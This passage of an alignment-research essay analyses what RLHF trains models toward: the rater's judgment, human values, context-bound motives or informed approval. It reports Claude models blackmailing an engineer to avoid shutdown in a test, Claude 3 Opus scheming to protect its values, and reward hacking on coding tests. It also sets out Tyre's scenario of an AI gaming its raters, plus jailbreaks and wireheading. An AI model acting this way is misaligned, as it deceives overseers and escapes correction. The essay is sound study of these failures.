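| Labels that follow the rater's judgment | Comparisons needed to pick out human values | Comparisons needed to prefer the rater's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 4,000 |
| 84%, roughly the figure for InstructGPT | 350 | 6,300 |
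| 55% | 17,000 | 354,000 |

A company with 100,000 comparisons is far past the window if 90% of its labels follow the rater, and inside it if 55% do, which agrees with Wentworth's story. But noise mostly shifts the window to larger datasets and hardly widens it. The upper edge is about 16 times the lower one at 90% and about 20 times at 55%. As long as more than half the labels follow the rater, disagreements still favour the rater's judgment on average, so random noise only delays the discovery of systematic mistakes. A company that keeps collecting comparisons from the same raters will eventually leave the window.

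Reducing the systematic mistakes would help much more. If the disagreement rate falls from 5% to 1% while $p$ stays at 0.55, the lower edge drops slightly, to about 14,000 comparisons, and the upper edge rises to about 1.8 million.

### Rival concepts of value

The 512-bit figure applies only if the learner has to write out the rater's mistakes from scratch. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a very good predictor wouldn't need to, because it would already have concepts of what people *say* about values, probably a different one for each of many groups. If the training data come from what people say, one of these concepts will fit the data better than human values do. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically where the 10–20% came from.

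This objection holds even when the labels are very noisy. Suppose the pretrained model has a concept of what each of 10,000 groups would approve of, and that picking out the raters' group takes 13 bits more than picking out human values, since $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$. At $p = 0.55$, the concept of what the raters would approve of makes up those 13 bits after about 9,200 comparisons. It takes 17,000 comparisons for human values to become a better hypothesis than coin flips, so they are never the learner's best hypothesis. The commenter suggested, without much confidence, that developers might find the concepts of what people say and temporarily remove them during training. Those concepts may be easier to identify than human values.

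*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies to a related worry, that there are too many rival abstractions of human values for an AI to settle on the right one. It suggests that the most natural of them may be a kind of minimal summary of the values that well-informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. That would make a good concept easier to pick out, but it wouldn't answer the commenter's objection, because the concept would fit the ratings no better than before.

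Byrnes asks what "human values" refers to. It might mean values as an ideal philosopher would define them after long reflection. Byrnes doubts that this is a natural abstraction, since he wouldn't recognise it himself if he saw ten examples. Or it might mean values as people use the term. A language model will certainly learn that from text, with no need for a theory of natural abstractions, but what it learns will be full of contradictions. Byrnes would not want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words, and expects it would produce a lot of virtue signalling and little improvement in the world. He thinks 10% is much too high. He does think developers should build an AI's motives around abstract concepts, such as trying to do what its programmer wants, but he thinks they still have a lot of work to do on choosing the concepts and noticing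 when they break down.

People dispute whether long reflection defines human values, but either way, the concept easiest to learn from text is not the one most people would want an AI to pursue.

Wentworth later said that nearly everyone had missed the post's distinction between the inputs to human values and the values themselves. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He is much less sure about the values, which vary across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. The 70% was for the inputs, and he raised it to at least 85%. In *The ambiguity of human values is a feature, not a bug*, he describes "human values" as a deliberate placeholder for something he can't yet define, and credits Byrnes with compelling arguments that his own attempts to define it so far aren't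 quite right.

This clarification weakens the original case considerably. A model that summarises research on school hours may have excellent concepts of grades and sleep but none of how much each should count. It would have to learn these relative weights from ratings, and a rater who cares only about grades will supply the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky objected that human values depend on the internals of human minds, which an AI doesn't share. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* replied that anyone who predicts people has to model those internals, and that treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do it. About a year and a half after writing the post, Wentworth answered that an AI may well have the human version of such a concept for predicting humans, but use it very differently than humans do. By then he no longer placed his hopes in this kind of training.

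### What networks do with wrong labels

Experiments on image classifiers seem at first to support the view that training selects human values. For *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took a standard set of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in every 101 were then correct, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. A network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of clean test images correctly.

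The network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 with 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result for certain networks. These networks approach the best possible classifier as the data grow, provided errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers and the chance of an error stays below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. For a choice between two drafts, $K = 2$, so any $p$ above 0.5 is enough.

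These results support the case for human values only if raters' errors are random. The noise that Rolnick and colleagues added could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else about the image. They also tried noise that favoured one particular wrong digit, and the network stayed accurate until that digit became about as common a label as the right one. When raters usually prefer a draft with a false citation, the wrong label is already more common than the right one on those drafts. A network that averages away the random errors will then learn the raters' consistent preference more accurately.

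OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used errors with a pattern. A small language model learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples, making its own kinds of mistake. A much larger model from the GPT-4 family trained on those labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

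The ceiling is how well the large model does after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Student models almost always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own when trained on correct labels. With the weakest supervisor, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced its confidence in its own answers. This is much like the mechanism Wentworth hoped for, because the large model had most of what it needed from pretraining and flawed labels were enough to bring it out.

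The worst results came from the task closest to RLHF, predicting the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there and rarely more than 20%. Even a student that recovered all of it would have learned the rater's judgment rather than human values, because the task's "correct" labels were those human comparisons.

The experiment may also have made it too easy for the students to avoid copying their supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models will probably have prominent concepts of how humans behave, while the students may have had no ready concept of how a small language model goes wrong. A model with human raters would then copy its raters' mistakes more easily than these students copied their supervisor's. The commenter who worried about concepts of what people say made much the same point.

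Later researchers have tried to choose which labels to use. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model could answer by itself, and used the model's own answers for those. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks. It suits questions of fact, where a capable model's own answer is probably better than a weak supervisor's. Developers would need some other reason to trust the model's answer over the rater's on questions about what to value. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if the earlier training data and the weak labels are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't converge on the true function, however much data there is. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes in its review of the field that models trained on weak supervisors' labels still fall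 short of models trained on correct labels. Confident errors do the most damage when the test cases differ from the training cases.

### What the pretrained model contributes

The case for human values requires pretraining to have an effect that lasts through training on ratings, and there is now direct evidence that it does. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma language models and others on Meta's Llama. Each reward model was given questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Those built on Gemma tended to give relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". Among their ten highest-scoring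 tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five words about relationships and none about achievement or choice, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or choice.

To rule out differences in the ratings, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models on identical preference data. When they used about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same amount of training data.

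So ratings leave some questions open, and pretraining settles them, as Wentworth's argument requires. But it settles them differently in different companies' models, so the results can't all be *the* human values. Gemma and Llama were both trained on large bodies of human writing but ended up with different priorities. This fits Wentworth's later view that it is easier to converge on what people care about than on how much each thing matters.

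Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that concepts from pretraining matter more than whether the reward describes the right goal. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* gives Turner's answer to Yudkowsky's entries 18 and 19, on the difficulty of aiming a system with rewards. Turner regards reward as a tool that changes how a network thinks. For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, and the treat isn't a description of what the dog should want. Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a network care about its reward data either, so the difficulty of aiming a system gives no special reason to expect a model to pursue ratings.

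Turner also disputes entry 21, which says that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. Turner argues that if an AI comes to care early in training about making bananas, it will have a reason to steer the rest of its training so that it keeps making them. Turner doesn't consider this argument conclusive. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that because current AIs grasp concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early, those concepts are more likely to end up structuring their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness.

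Turner's reply doesn't address entry 20, which is about raters' predictable mistakes. If raters reliably reward false citations, training strengthens whatever thinking produced them, whether or not the model cares about reward. An honest motive formed early in training would have to persist despite that reinforcement.

One of Turner's suggestions was to add more examples of people helping each other to the pretraining text, so that training would be more likely to build motives out of the concept of helping. Anthropic has since tried something similar. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of chat and hadn't covered situations where the model acts on its own, so the models fell back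 on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The team then compared ways of training this out. Training on transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the score of the preference model used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because its scores were a poor measure of conduct in this setting. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values cut the rate to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of imitation tests 28 times its size, and did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution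 (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs, none aimed at blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These results are hard to explain if models learn only narrow habits. Training on advice about somebody else's dilemma changed what the model did in its own, so the training seems to have picked out something broad that the model already had. However, Claude wrote the examples and revised them to fit the constitution, so they didn't come from human ratings. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Developers chose the concept and worked hard to point to it, which is closer to Byrnes's advice than to alignment by default. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating, and those are the cases that distinguish pursuing human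 values from pursuing ratings. Even after training, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that a model can know the character well without fully adopting it.

### The evidence from jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from February 2026, considers a rule for which flawed ratings aren't the problem, that a model shouldn't help people do obvious, serious harm. The rule is simple and common in human writing, and no rater marks a recipe for a chemical weapon as a good answer. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models to follow it. If training makes models converge on human values anywhere, it should do so here. Yet people keep finding unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get models to break the rule, even though the models seem to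 know that the request is harmful. The post concludes that models learned narrow habits of refusal that fit the training examples.

One commenter replied that a language model can play many characters, and that many jailbreaks work by bringing out a different one. The helpful assistant may have good values but not be the character answering. Other jailbreaks tell the assistant a false story in which helping would be right. The commenter called such an assistant conned rather than misaligned, and added that the trick could work only on a model that had absorbed some morality. The post's author agreed that it makes more sense to call a character aligned than a whole model, but answered that people need the whole model to be safe. The author argued that if alignment came easily, it should also be easy to make the well-behaved character answer nearly every time.

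The author's reply is right about safety, and the commenter's explanation fits what Anthropic found when it changed the AI's name. Both count against the strong claim that a capable model will settle on human values because they are common in its data. They are weaker evidence against Wentworth's view, since Wentworth put the chance at 10% and never expected the result to be robust. Jailbreaks are also hard to reconcile with the view that training produces a model that pursues ratings, because a rater would give instructions for a chemical weapon the lowest possible rating, and a model that pursued high ratings would have refused.

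## The case that training selects no single target

A jailbroken model does things that its raters would rate poorly and that most people would think wrong, perhaps because it has no overall target. On this view, training on feedback leaves a model with habits and drives, each tied to the kind of situation in which it earned reward. On familiar tasks, these can look like a single goal because the same ratings shaped them all.

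### Reward strengthens whatever came before it

Alex Turner made the best-known argument for this view in 2022. He claimed that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that a system trained with rewards won't generally learn to pursue them. His argument covers the family of algorithms that developers usually apply to language models. After the model acts and receives a reward, the algorithm adjusts the network so that the computations behind the rewarded action have more influence next time. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent reward.

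Turner imagines a robot that learns to tidy up while a person presses a button to reward it. Just before each press, the network computes something like "there is trash in the middle of my view, so grab it", and the press strengthens that computation. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But no thought about the button has ever led to a reward, so the robot has no drive to press it.

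Turner agrees that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal in every training room is also the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything. Taken literally, they imply that a learner would become addicted to any sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world.

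The red-object answer is weaker for human ratings, because highly rated answers aren't always accurate. Raters who reward false citations select against a pure drive for accuracy, but they don't necessarily produce a drive for ratings. A model with a drive for accuracy and a habit of adding impressive references to research summaries would earn the same ratings as one that pursued ratings, and neither the drive nor the habit refers to a rater.

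Turner has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that a system early in training wouldn't have any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward before they receive their first rating, and he now thinks training is more likely to produce a model that seeks reward than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

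### Rules learned early

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre doubts that training would leave an AI motivated only by the rating process and not by what the ratings were about. Ratings reinforce both doing what looks good and doing what is good, and he expects the AI's motives to include some of each. He thinks an AI might learn a simple rule against hurting people early in training, and this would be one of the good motives.

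Tyre suggests a way such a rule could survive the rest of training, though he admits his reasoning led him to a bizarre scenario. An AI that already cares about not hurting people, and that understands how training changes it, has a reason to protect that concern. It could predict its raters' mistakes and go along with them, so that training has nothing to correct. After deployment it would act on what it had wanted all along, which might be some mixture of manipulating ratings and not hurting anyone.

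Tyre also has a more ordinary reason, which is that simple rules take little computation. People would probably lie more and calculate their own advantage more if they had the brainpower to do it well. Since they don't, actually caring about their friends works about as well as constant calculation. He expects this to matter less for AIs, which can have much more computing capacity, but thinks that a mind of any size will meet problems where following a simple rule works better than calculating everything.

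The rule would still have to generalize the right amount, and the training examples don't show where it should stop. "Don't violate anyone's bodily autonomy" and "do what the raters will mark highly" both explain every bad mark for stabbing or shooting someone. Tyre concedes that with enough training the model might learn the broader rule, since it fits each rating at least as well.

Human evolution gives Tyre some hope that a drive can stop at a useful level. Natural selection did poorly at making people want to leave descendants, but surprisingly well at making them want status. That drive still works in careers and cultures that didn't exist when it evolved, even though the marks of high status are completely different. Tyre adds that he may be choosing status as the target only because people ended up wanting it. The example also offers little comfort because status helped people leave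 descendants, which is what selection rewarded, and a drive for high ratings would likewise help a model get what training rewards.

Wentworth thinks that how many such instincts a powerful AI keeps will depend on when it becomes powerful. If that happens during training, further training will probably wear them away. If it happens afterwards, for instance because someone finds a better way to prompt an existing model, the first AI to improve itself rapidly may be only just general enough to do so. It may then still have many instincts, as humans did when they became just general enough to take over the planet.

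### Partial motives that add up to reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris) uses the term *optimal kludge* for a set of motives that together earn the maximum reward, even though none of them is a desire for reward. If the paper's coding agent wanted to pass correct tests, pass faulty tests and score well with the reward model, and gave these three motives the right weights, it would rank every action as the reward does. If it gave twice the correct weight to the reward model's score, it would give up a test worth 1 point of reward to raise that score by 0.6, for a net loss of 0.4. Training would then adjust the weights.

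"Motive" here means anything that favours actions according to their expected results, even something as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. Some motives are *sparse*: the model always has them but can rarely act on them. A wish to pass faulty tests, for example, has no effect when there are no faulty tests. Other motives are *context-dependent*, meaning the model has them only in some situations. Both kinds need to agree with reward only over a narrow range of cases, so what the model learns could include rules and routines that aren't aimed at any result.

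Mallen and Shlegeris also give the main reason to doubt that models end up this way. A model entering a new training environment has no habit suited to it, but may well be able to predict which actions would earn reward. If the model has a general motive, such as wanting reward, it can act on those predictions immediately, and training then strengthens that motive. They compare this with how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising their training text. A general pattern helps in many places and so receives many more updates.

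A toy calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose training covers $N$ kinds of task in equal shares. Each rewarded attempt strengthens the habit for that kind of task by $a$, and a general motive by $b$. After $T$ attempts, each habit has strength $aT/N$ and the general motive has strength $bT$, so the general motive is stronger when

$$N > \frac{a}{b}$$

If each attempt at a task strengthens the habit specific to that kind of task 20 times as much as the general motive, the general motive becomes stronger than any one habit once there are more than 20 kinds of task. With five kinds, each habit stays four times as strong as the general motive. The calculation assumes that the general motive plays a part in every attempt and that there is always more reward to gain. Once the habits earn nearly full reward, training does little to strengthen anything else.

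So the counterargument fails if training contains too little variety, and Mallen and Shlegeris think this is quite likely. They measure variety by the number of different reward functions, which may be small even when there are millions of prompts. If a company used one reward model for conversation and automated tests for code, two motives might be enough to cover both. One could easily be a desire for high scores from the reward model. A kludge can therefore contain the motive that Wentworth worries about, though only in chats.

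The counterargument also assumes that training continues until the model's behaviour is close to optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect that. A model might mostly have the motives its developers intended, with a few minor unintended ones that collect the reward the intended ones miss. Speed also favours specific habits, since acting on a habit is quicker than reasoning about reward each time. But a reward-seeking model could use the same habits and fall back on reasoning when they fail. A commenter on the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth writes that Turner's arguments make sense for training like ChatGPT's, where a system imitates text and then gets feedback on individual actions, but finds them unconvincing for systems clever enough to keep finding and absorbing new information, which would constantly meet new situations.

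### Evidence from mazes and from language models

The two kinds of partial motive are hard to tell apart from outside. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cares about reward hacking (getting reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) when it writes code but behaves well in chats. They also mention Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that occasionally schemes to protect its values. It schemes for animal welfare in some situations where animals are at stake, and for long-run harmlessness in some others. The model may hold each value only in its own setting, or it may hold both everywhere and act on whichever one the situation makes relevant.

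Experiments on small agents can be cleaner because researchers can control everything the agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze, where each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned to find a single object. Another 96 started as copies of those twelve and then learned to find a second object. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each, and included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

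The agents were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object, like a chess rating. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. But after the second stage, an agent was still somewhat attracted to the features of its first goal, even those the second goal didn't share. If the two goals had a feature in common, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

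Their mathematical model explains why. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the goal's total reaches a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 4 and the agent learns colour and shape equally fast. An agent trained on a red cross ends up valuing red at 2 and crosses at 2. If its next goal is a red diamond, the diamond starts at 2 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 2 points evenly, which raises red to 3 and diamonds to 1. Although the agent was most recently rewarded for finding diamonds, it would choose a blue cross over a blue diamond about 73% of the time.

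This is a plausible mechanism for Tyre's early rules. If an existing motive already earns most of the reward, training strengthens a new one less. The experiment also shows that a mixture of drives need not produce erratic behaviour. These agents had several separate attractions that added up, and the result looked like one stable set of preferences.

However, Brown and Young found that a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model. Early learning had a detectable lasting effect, but order explained little of the overall variation. They used one type of network, one kind of maze and a single training run for each agent. The study shows that motives can mix, but because every test took place in a maze, it provides little evidence about whether a model has different motives in different settings.

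In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from an Anthropic team that investigates why deployed models misbehave. About seven months earlier, *Teaching Claude Why* reported that training Claude on advice about other people's dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself. Some training apparently does affect behaviour in situations very different from the training examples, though much of it does not.

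Results from reinforcement learning are similarly mixed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its models on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Beneficial Trait RL* with public models and their own data. The method worked on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which improved in subject areas outside its training and was less affected by prompts meant to give it a bad character. The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

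The result on GPT-OSS-20B would be very surprising if feedback could teach only narrow habits. The failures would be just as surprising if training always produced a general motive. Researchers need to know what determines which outcome occurs, and until recently they have mostly relied on verbal arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each pressure in a training run contributes to making a trait more common.

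### A different target in each situation

If a model has a mixture of motives, it may not pursue any single target. The table shows how a hypothetical model's motives could change with context, using the summarising example and some other common tasks.

| Situation | What training rewarded there | What might guide the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a paragraph that the rater can read in full | Accuracy and clarity | Any of the five targets, since they agree |
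| Summary of fifty papers | References that look convincing after ten minutes | The rater's judgment |
| Code scored by automated tests | Passing tests, including faulty ones | The recorded label, or just a habit of making tests pass |
| Advice on a user's ethical dilemma | Careful reasoning about who might be harmed | Something close to human values |
| A file of ratings that the model can edit | Nothing, because it never came up | Whichever habit the situation happens to trigger |

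The model in the last row is the hardest to predict. If it has only a habit of tidying code, it may leave the file alone. If editing the file resembles making a test pass, it may give itself top marks. Having no single target doesn't make a model safe. Mallen and Shlegeris think some kludges would lead a model to seize power when it got the chance, while others would leave it behaving much as it did in training.

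Some of these habits don't involve pursuing any of the five targets. If raters started to mark down tidy references, a model that pursued ratings would stop adding them as soon as it learned of the change, while a model that only had a habit of adding them would continue until further training changed the habit.

A mixture also makes it risky to test a model in one setting and use it in another. The overall regret is the average of the regret in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. Suppose 95% of requests are chats with an average regret of 0.01, and 5% are coding tasks with an average regret of 2. The overall average is about 0.11 per request, and coding accounts for 91% of it. A developer who tested only chats would measure an average of just 0.01.

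## The case for training toward informed approval

A company that trains a model on ratings can decide whom to ask, what to show them and how to use their answers. Some researchers think it should use those choices to aim for informed approval, which is what the rater would say if they understood everything the model knows. Informed approval is a safer target than the raw rating because an informed rater would mark down a draft with a false citation. It is also easier to specify than human values because the rater only has to understand the action they are judging.

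### Choosing what an overseer would rate highest

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on simulated robots and Atari games, proposed a design of this kind in 2014. He imagines an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For every action Arthur could take, it estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

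$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's rating of } a \text{ after long consideration}\big]$$

Christiano calls this an *approval-directed agent*. A goal-directed chess program chooses the move most likely to win, whereas Arthur chooses the move Hugh would think best, and rejects a stronger one if Hugh couldn't understand why it was better. So Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two could make.

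In the summarising example, an approval-directed model would predict what the rater would think of each draft after an hour reading the sleep study, and would give the honest summary. The actual rater, who has ten minutes, might still mark it down.

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano explains why good actions should be easier to define than good outcomes. Judging an outcome might require evaluating billions of years of history, in societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, while judging an action requires everything the AI knows but nothing beyond it. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and its evidence gives box A a 70% chance of holding it. A judge with the same evidence and as much time to think will approve of choosing box A, even if the diamond turns out to be in box B, because the AI had no way of choosing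 better. The AI can therefore be trained without anyone having to find the diamond.

A company could collect real data on something close to informed approval by having people study an action for a week with the help of existing AI systems. It could then train on their verdicts. Christiano leaves open whether a week of help would be enough for people to understand everything the AI understands.

A judge who knows more than the AI can also cause trouble. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Graded ratings can fix this if they reflect what is at stake as well as which option was best. If Hugh gives an unnecessary detour 0.999, because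 it wastes only a few minutes, and gives driving onto a collapsing bridge 0, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999. Driving across still has 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

### When the ratings are wrong

Christiano's main argument for the design's safety is that it would "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after a quick glance, Arthur will do half-hearted work, and Hugh will soon notice. A goal-directed AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, since people would otherwise correct it, but Arthur hides a mistake only if Hugh would approve of hiding it.

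That argument is convincing when the overseer is careless, but much less so when the overseer has a consistent bias. Raters who reliably reward impressive citations are unlikely to notice the problem, because they caused it by not checking the citations.

Christiano's answer depends on a distinction between reported and real approval. Hugh may give a high rating to an action he has misunderstood, and an AI that searches for high ratings may find that action. But Christiano suggests that Arthur could also choose the steps of its own reasoning by asking what Hugh would approve of. Hugh would not approve of the step "look for a citation the rater won't check", so Arthur wouldn't start the search that exploits his mistake. One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors from actions to reasoning steps, because he can misjudge those too. The objection seems right, though the citation step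 is easier to judge than a finished summary with forty references.

*Possibility of act-based agents*, by IssaRice, collects several comments that question whether the two kinds of agent really differ. One commenter accepts that an approval-directed agent isn't meant to pick whichever action scores highest, because its overseer would disapprove of choosing that way. But without the mathematics of what the agent does instead, the commenter can't tell whether it would end up doing much the same thing, with the same problems. Arthur, as the formula above defines it, does maximize a score. It still differs from the other kind of agent because it compares actions by what Hugh would think of them and has no separate aim of making Hugh's future ratings high.

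Christiano ended the 2014 proposal by discussing some pitfalls. Thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities, or convince him that he lives in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions seem much safer. Arthur might also model the wrong overseer, one who approves only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh so that Hugh doesn't correct the error. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify Hugh is unlikely to pick out another mind that capable. He also isn't very worried that Arthur won't know what Hugh wants, since even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh dislikes losing control, and Arthur can always ask.

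*Abstract approval-direction* adds that when real people supply the ratings, training favours actions that distort the judgment of anyone who looks at them, even if nobody ever carries those actions out. Some researchers consider this problem fatal to the whole approach.

### Judging plans by the current standard

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the alignment researcher Abram Demski compared approval-direction with an older solution to a simpler problem. Steven Byrnes set out the parallel in four parts in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026). He doubts that Christiano's methods for building such agents would work, but thinks the idea behind them is worth keeping.

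In the simpler problem, an agent has a utility function, which is software that assigns a number to each outcome. If the agent tries to maximize the function's output, its best plan is to edit the function. An *observation-utility agent* avoids this by scoring every plan with its current function. For example, if that function counts accurate summaries, a plan to edit the function scores zero because it produces no summaries.

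But an agent that no longer has an incentive to edit the function can still raise its score by manipulating a person, if the function measures how much that person likes the result. Demski calls this the hard problem of *wireheading*, which means getting reward by tampering with its source. In Byrnes's version of the parallel, an approval-directed agent solves this problem by considering what the person as they are now would think of the plan. The scores in the table are invented.

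| How the agent scores a plan | Write an accurate summary | Tamper | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the utility function will output afterwards | 10 | 1,000,000, after editing the function | Edits the function |
| What the current function gives the expected result | 10 | 0 | Writes the summary |
| What the rater will say afterwards | 7 | 10, after manipulating the rater | Manipulates the rater |
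| What the current rater thinks of the plan | 7 | 1 | Writes the summary |

Judging the model's plan, as in the last row, can also catch the false citation. A rater who sees only the finished draft needs an hour to discover that the study measured sleep. A rater who sees the plan, "cite a study of sleep as if it had measured grades", would reject it immediately. The rater can therefore give an informed verdict without extra reading, provided the plan describes the relevant facts in terms the rater understands.

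Demski points out that a real person can't inspect the agent's plans. Byrnes notes that people consider several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful AI work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. An AI's plans may also use concepts that nobody else can understand. So the agent needs a learned model of the person, which can be wrong.

Demski's example of a system learning to build bridges shows how hard this is to fix. People label examples of bridge-building, and the system learns a concept that fits the labels. The concept "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" always fits at least as well as bridge-building itself. More examples don't help, because people can't label the same example both ways. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything and the two concepts differ. For that to work, the AI would have to explain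 its model of the world in a way people can follow, which is itself a large unsolved problem.

The stand-in also limits the agent to what the person understands. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a term he made up. A faithful copy of the AI's current supervisor has no idea whether that's a good plan, but informed approval would require a supervisor who understood it.

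### Approval one step at a time

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested a training method close to approval-direction. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn to prepare a cheat now and collect on it afterwards. Under MONA, training adjusts each action using only

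$$r_t = r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the task and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead, but the model earns nothing from what actually happens later.

David Lindner, one of the researchers, described a coding experiment in episode 43 of the podcast *AXRP*. The model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its second reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it often wrote one trivial test, such as an empty list for which the right output was zero, and then a program that always returned zero. MONA removed the incentive to do this.

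Suppose, for example, that an overseer gives trivial tests 0.6 and thorough ones 0.8, and the program then earns 1.0 on trivial tests and 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests by 1.6 to 1.5. MONA compares only the overseer's scores for the tests, so it favours thorough ones. The overseer only has to rate the preparation for a cheat slightly below honest work, even without knowing that the cheat is coming.

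Filan asked what would happen if the overseer rated trivial and thorough tests equally. The overseer was a language model instructed to judge whether the tests were correct, and trivial tests can be correct. Lindner thought it probably also favoured thorough tests. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone, so the result partly reflects that overseer's preferences.

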